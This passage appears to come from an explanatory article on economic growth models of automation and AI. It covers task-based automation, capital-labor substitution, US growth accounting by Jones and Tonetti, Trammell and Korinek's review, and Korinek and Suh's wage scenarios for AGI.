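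In the third simulation, 30 years of automation alternate with 30 years without any, and A grows by 0.4% a year throughout. This can produce a period of slow growth and a high capital share, as in the United States in recent years. Aghion and colleagues caution that other parameter values give very different results.

Balanced growth is possible in one other case, when better machines augment only capital and exactly offset the depletion. In the worked example, automation lowers A_K from 4 to 2.78, and machines that are 44% more productive would bring it back to 4. The only net change would then be a 56% rise in A_L. Once the capital stock had also grown by 56%, from 4 to 6.25, output and wages would be 56% higher and labor's share would be back at 80%.

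Nothing in the model makes the two rates match. Aghion and colleagues concede that this looks like a knife-edge result, but they cite the schooling model of Grossman and colleagues, in which something similar happens for economic reasons. Benjamin Jones and Xiaojie Liu extended the idea in 2024 with a model in which innovators decide what to automate. Balanced growth can emerge long before automation is complete because better machines lower capital's share while automation raises it.

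### Evidence from US growth accounting

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, estimated both forces for the United States. (Charles Jones also co-developed the 2017 model.) They calculated A_L from output per worker and the labor share, then A_K from total factor productivity. They set σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, at 0.3. Most estimates of the elasticity between capital and labor are higher because firms also automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labor easier to substitute for each other than tasks are.

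In the private business sector from 1950 to 2023, A_L grew by 2.3% a year and A_K fell by 1.0% a year. Capital depletion is a more plausible explanation for the fall in A_K than machines getting worse for 70 years, which is what the fall would mean if A_K measured their quality.

In the second step, Jones and Tonetti separated automation from improvements within tasks, which required a measure of β. They had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI research tool, list at least 100 essential tasks in each sector and estimate how far firms had automated each one in each decade. By this measure, β in private business rose from 33% in 1950 to 81% in 2023, and firms automated an average of 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

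With σ at 0.3, automation at that speed raises A_L by 1.7/0.7, or 2.4% a year, which accounts for all of its growth. People's productivity within tasks and all other sources that affect both factors therefore contributed almost nothing. Since total factor productivity grew by 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%, machines must have improved quickly at their tasks. In the March 2026 version of their paper, Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines' productivity grew at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's in private business, and at least 3 points faster in every sector they studied. An earlier version put the gap at 5 points or more.

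These are lower bounds if the tasks that firms automate use at least as much labor as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks that are hard for people tend to be easy for machines. The size of the gap is much less certain than its prominence in the paper suggests. It stays positive for other values of σ, at 2.2 points with σ = 0.1 and 6.2 points with σ = 0.5. But if the true automation rate were half what the AI tool reported, the lower bound in private business would be only 0.1 points. Jones and Liu, who assumed that automation and better machines were the only sources of productivity growth, found that machines in US manufacturing had improved little at their tasks since 1960.

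If better machines had exactly offset depletion, A_K would have stayed constant. It was nearly constant only in the motor vehicle industry, where it grew by 0.1% a year. However, official statistics adjust capital for quality, so some of the improvement in machines appears as growth in K. Capital's share is a better test, because it stays constant when effective capital grows as fast as output. That share was 35% in 1950 and 33% in both 1975 and 2000, but 42% in 2023. Better machines therefore roughly offset depletion from 1950 to 2000, but depletion has been stronger since then.

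Jones and Tonetti also calculated what would have happened if firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 while machines kept improving at the tasks already automated. Private business would have lost at least 87% of its growth in total factor productivity. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of the tasks, but capital's share would have fallen almost to zero, and further improvements would have added very little to output.

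### Projections and the weak-link assumption

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti added research to the model. New ideas improve machines, better machines lead to more automation, and the extra output funds more research. If AI continues the pattern of private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than under constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is close to 10% by 2040. Jones (2026) raised the top growth figure for this fast case to 13% in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, his slides for a May 2026 talk. Jones and Tonetti then released the paper through the National Bureau of Economic Research in November.

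Growth accelerates slowly because σ is well below one, so the tasks that people still do are "weak links" that limit total output. Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if AI became infinitely productive at all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of GDP. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by less than a fifth.

This calculation holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out the labor-augmenting effect of automation. Cognitive workers would presumably look for other jobs. If they were as productive in those jobs as the people already doing them, the labor available for the remaining tasks would double, and output would rise by about 48%. Weak links would still limit the gain, but much less.

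There is some direct evidence for weak links. The share of US business income going to owners of computers and related technology fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect this fall if σ is below one.

Critics mostly accept that evidence but dispute how long people will remain the weak links. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that a single stock of ideas in the model improves machines at every task in fixed proportions, whereas in practice research should shift toward the most expensive bottlenecks because they offer inventors the largest profits. He adds that the model makes capital and labor perfect substitutes within each task, which rules out AI that helps a person do a bottleneck task faster.

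Bayesian Investor objects in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) that σ stops mattering for this purpose once machines can do the remaining tasks. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing some work for at least several decades, such as caring for dementia patients, rewiring renovated buildings and running kindergarten classes. Bayesian Investor expects AI to outperform people by about 2030 at whichever of these tasks are needed for growth, and predicts growth of at least 30% a year by 2040. That forecast depends on general-purpose robots arriving around the end of the decade. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, so they cannot show whether AI has already changed the speed of automation.

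The assumed speed of automation greatly affects growth even when tasks remain gross complements. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, and growth reaches 15% a year although people still do most of the other work.

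## How Trammell and Korinek treat capital that can replace labor

In the models of Acemoglu and Restrepo and of Aghion and colleagues, people remain useful as long as there is some work that only they can do. Trammell and Korinek (2023) ask what happens when machines can do that work too. Their paper, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reviews many models of AI and growth in a common notation. In the heavily revised version of September 2025, they say the central question is whether and when AI will make capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. In terms of the production function, the question is whether AI will raise σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, above one.

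A simple rule in the 2023 version shows why σ = 1 is the critical value. It assumes a constant labor force and a CES function without weights. Capital can then sustain growth at a rate equal to the saving rate times A_K, minus depreciation. Long-run growth equals the lower of this rate and the growth rate of A_L if σ is below one, and the higher of the two if σ is above one. With saving of 20%, depreciation of 5% and A_K = 0.5, capital can sustain growth of 5% a year. If A_L grows by 2% a year, raising σ from below one to above one increases long-run growth from 2% to 5%, even though technology improves no faster.

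### The direction of invention

A higher σ may also change what people invent. In *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, Acemoglu (2003) modelled scientists who choose between inventing goods that workers make and goods that capital makes. More goods of the first kind raise A_L, and more of the second raise A_K. In his model, the reward for labor-augmenting research is proportional to total wages, and the reward for capital-augmenting research to total capital income.

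If σ is below one and capital's share is unusually high, scientists work on improving capital. This makes effective capital more plentiful and lowers capital's share until the rewards for improving capital and labor balance. After that, scientists do just enough capital-augmenting research to replace technologies that become obsolete, so A_K stays constant while A_L keeps rising. Profit incentives thus lead to the form of progress that Uzawa's theorem requires.

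When σ is above one, better capital raises capital's share, which makes improving capital still more profitable. In the 2025 revision, Trammell and Korinek conclude that it is then typically efficient to develop only capital-augmenting technology, if labor-augmenting technology costs the same to develop. Acemoglu, however, found that balanced growth becomes unstable and the economy moves toward one of two other paths. Either all research goes into capital and growth explodes, or all research goes into labor and consumption grows at a constant rate, faster than capital. By his reasoning, the outcome depends on whether capital's share is above or below the level at which improving capital and improving labor are equally profitable. AI that raised both σ and capital's share would push research toward capital.

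Acemoglu's model also leaves out automation. If automation accounts for most of the growth in A_L, as Jones and Tonetti estimate, inventors may already have been working mainly on capital.

### Growth under perfect substitution

The simplest case is perfect substitution, in which

Y = A_K K + A_L L.

If a unit of output can become a machine, A_K is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. With A_K = 0.5, each machine produces enough for half a new one. If people save a fifth of this, they add a tenth of a machine for each existing one, while a twentieth wears out, so the capital stock grows by 5% a year. Workers also add to output, but if only A_L improves and A_L L grows more slowly than capital, labor's share falls toward zero and long-run growth is still 5% a year.

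Now suppose that A_K rises by 2% a year. Once capital produces almost everything, output grows by about 7% a year, 5% from additional machines and 2% from better ones. Better machines also build new machines faster, so growth keeps accelerating. After 35 years, A_K has doubled to 1, the capital stock grows by 15% a year and output by 17%. People could slow the acceleration by saving less as they get richer, but Trammell and Korinek show that households with standard preferences would not cut saving fast enough to stop it.

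Trammell and Korinek explain in the 2023 version that Aghion and colleagues reach the same result for full automation. Even if tasks remain gross complements, capital and labor become perfect substitutes once machines can do every task, and output approaches A_K K. If A_K keeps growing at a constant rate, the growth rate of output rises without limit, although output is finite at every date. The revision adds that if machines also take over research, output in the main model becomes infinite at a finite date, so something the model omits would have to limit output.

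Growth can be fast without labor's share of income falling to zero. If machines can build machines without people, but producing consumer goods takes both capital and labor, combined in a Cobb-Douglas function, labor keeps a constant share of the income from consumer goods. Trammell and Korinek set this case aside because it depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor, being exactly one in that sector.

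If σ had already risen above one, both the growth rate and capital's share should be rising. William Nordhaus looked for these signs and concluded that, on balance, the evidence up to 2020 did not show them. According to the revision, extending his analysis to 2025 does not change this conclusion. Trammell and Korinek caution that a transformation that starts with automated research might give little warning in economic data.

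### When robots become worth building

Capital could also come to replace labor because wages rise, without any improvement in robots. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek illustrate this with the function

Y = A (zK)^α (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α).

Here z is the fraction of capital that firms use as equipment for workers. They use the rest as robots, and each unit of robots does the work of θ people. At first equipment is scarce and labor is cheap, so firms build no robots. As capital accumulates, wages rise but the cost of a robot does not. Firms start to build robots once

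K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α).

Before this threshold, z is one and the function is Cobb-Douglas, so Hicks-neutral progress produces balanced growth. If α is one third and A grows by 1% a year, output grows by 1.5% a year.

After the threshold, firms divide capital between equipment and robots so that both earn the same return, and the function becomes

Y = cA (θ^(1−α) K + θ^(−α) L),

where c is a constant. Capital and labor are now perfect substitutes, and one can no longer rewrite a rise in A as a rise in A_L alone. The same Hicks-neutral progress that gave steady growth now makes growth accelerate, even if θ never changes.

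However, the acceleration can be very slow. With a saving rate of 20%, depreciation of 5% and a constant θ, growth in this example is 1.5% at the threshold, 1.9% fifty years later and 3.1% after a century. The first robots are barely worth building, so they add little to output. Growth rises much more if machines improve quickly. The 2023 version describes a model by Robin Hanson in which the cost of effective capital halves every two years, and growth rises from 4.3% a year before the threshold to 45% after it.

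Trammell and Korinek conclude that if machines that can do all work are possible, however expensive, rising wages will eventually make them profitable. How soon this happens depends heavily on how fast the machines improve.

### What happens to wages

Wages can hold steady or rise while labor's share of income falls. As in the earlier models, a rise in A_K cannot lower wages when capital and labor are the only factors, returns to scale are constant and A_L does not change. If capital and labor are perfect substitutes, the wage equals A_L, however good or numerous the machines are. If σ is above one but finite, wages grow at 1/σ times the growth rate of output, even when A_L is constant. For example, if output grows by 10% a year and σ is 2, wages rise by 5% a year while labor's share falls toward zero.

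Trammell and Korinek compare robots with immigrants. If immigrants have the same mix of skills as the existing population, wages return to their old level once the capital stock has grown to match the larger workforce. If their skills differ, existing workers gain on average, but those who compete most directly with the immigrants may lose.

But better robots can also draw capital away from workers. In another example from the revision, one sector uses only robots and the other uses workers and equipment:

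Y = A_K (1 − z)K + (zK)^α (A_L L)^(1−α).

Once robots are productive enough for firms to use them, firms shift capital from equipment to robots until both earn the same return, A_K. Total output is then

Y = A_K K + Ã L, where Ã is proportional to A_L × A_K^(−α/(1−α)).

The wage equals Ã, which falls when A_K rises. Better robots therefore augment capital and deplete labor, the reverse of what automation does in Aghion and colleagues' model when tasks are gross complements. Workers have less equipment, although their skills are unchanged. Wages rise only if A_L grows more than α/(1 − α) times as fast as A_K. If α is one third, A_L has to grow at least half as fast as A_K to keep wages from falling, and doubling the productivity of robots while A_L stays constant lowers wages by 29%.

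In the threshold model too, the effect of technology on wages depends on which part of the technology improves. After the threshold, additional capital no longer raises wages, because firms can turn it into robots that compete with workers. Wages then grow at the growth rate of A minus α times the growth rate of θ. If A grows by 1% a year and α is one third, wages rise by 1.5% a year before the threshold. After it, they rise by 1% a year if θ is constant and fall if θ grows by more than 3% a year.

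### Land and other fixed factors

These results change if production also needs a factor that nobody can produce. Let X be a fixed amount of land, in the broad sense that includes natural resources, and let μ be its share of income:

Y = A F(K, L)^(1−μ) X^μ.

If capital can replace labor in F, long-run growth is the growth rate of A divided by μ, the share of natural resources. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek put this share below 5%. At 5%, growth of 1% a year in A makes output grow 20% a year, compared with 1.5% in an economy without land in which capital receives a third of income. Growth is much faster than before automation, but it no longer accelerates. With the share of 8 to 9% that Casey and Horii report for the United States, growth would instead be about 12% a year.

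Wages do much worse than output. Capital and output grow at the same rate in the long run, so the return on capital is constant. If a worker is a perfect substitute for a fixed amount of capital, the worker's wage must be constant too. Hicks-neutral progress therefore leaves wages stagnant while output grows by 20% a year. If progress is purely capital-augmenting, wages fall at the rate at which A_K grows, because each machine earns the same return but does the work of more and more people.

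This pessimistic result requires capital and labor to be nearly perfect substitutes. With capital-augmenting progress, wages still rise if ρ is below 1 − μ, which is equivalent to σ below 20 when land's share is 5%.

If land is a gross complement to everything else, growth eventually stops and landowners receive almost all income. Trammell and Korinek think this limit is unlikely to bind in the foreseeable future, noting that people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface.

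### Whether wages rise before they fall

In the revision, Trammell and Korinek also claim that automation robustly raises wages at first, because a rise in β at present amounts to a rise in A_L. But automation also lowers A_K, and wages fell in the earlier example with scarce capital. The claim therefore needs the condition that capital is not too scarce.

Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) provides numbers for testing Trammell and Korinek's claim. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can perform every task that people can.) Korinek and Suh use the same task model with σ = 0.5 between tasks, and choose a capital stock of 4.6 per worker and a β of 0.608 so that labor receives 66% of income. If β rises to 0.65 while the capital stock stays fixed, their formulas imply that wages fall by 5%. With that capital stock, wages are highest at a β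 of about 0.58, slightly below the starting value. If the capital stock grows until its return is back at the original level, which takes 29% more capital, wages end up 16.5% higher. Trammell and Korinek's claim can therefore fail while capital is fixed, but it holds in this example once capital has adjusted.

Korinek and Suh describe the path of wages as a race between automation and capital accumulation. Labor loses the race when K/L falls to β/(1 − β). Capital is then spread so thinly over the automated tasks that firms put people to work alongside machines, and the wage falls to the return on capital. With the capital stock fixed at 4.6, this happens when machines can do 82% of tasks, and the wage is then 64% below its starting level. Korinek and Suh simulate four scenarios in which households choose how much to save:

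| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Rise indefinitely, roughly in line with output growth of 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, the rest slowly | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

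Output eventually grows by 18% a year in both AGI scenarios, but wages stay at the return on capital.

If some tasks always remain for people, faster automation raises wage growth up to a point. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, long-run wage growth is twice the rate at which firms automate the remaining tasks, for rates up to 9% a year. Above 9%, capital cannot accumulate fast enough to keep up, and wage growth declines, reaching zero at 18%. Korinek and Suh also find that if society reserved enough jobs for people, such as those of judges and priests, wages would keep growing even when machines could do everything.

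The outlook for wages is much less optimistic with a fixed factor. When Korinek and Suh add to their business-as-usual scenario a fixed factor that receives 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years and fall to the return on capital by year 25. Their simulation has no technical progress besides automation, so capital accumulation eventually stops while automation continues.

The level of wages after full automation is much harder to predict than their rise and fall. Korinek and Suh assume that a unit of capital and a worker are equally productive in every automated task. In the revision, Trammell and Korinek warn that past data cannot confirm this, because nobody observes the technology terms directly. While σ is below one, the data can be used to estimate only the combined effect of A_L and the weight on labor in the production function. If σ = 0.5, doubling both leaves past output,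 wages and factor shares unchanged. But under perfect substitution the wage is the product of the two, so doubling both would make it four times as high, enough to offset the entire 64% fall in Korinek and Suh's example.
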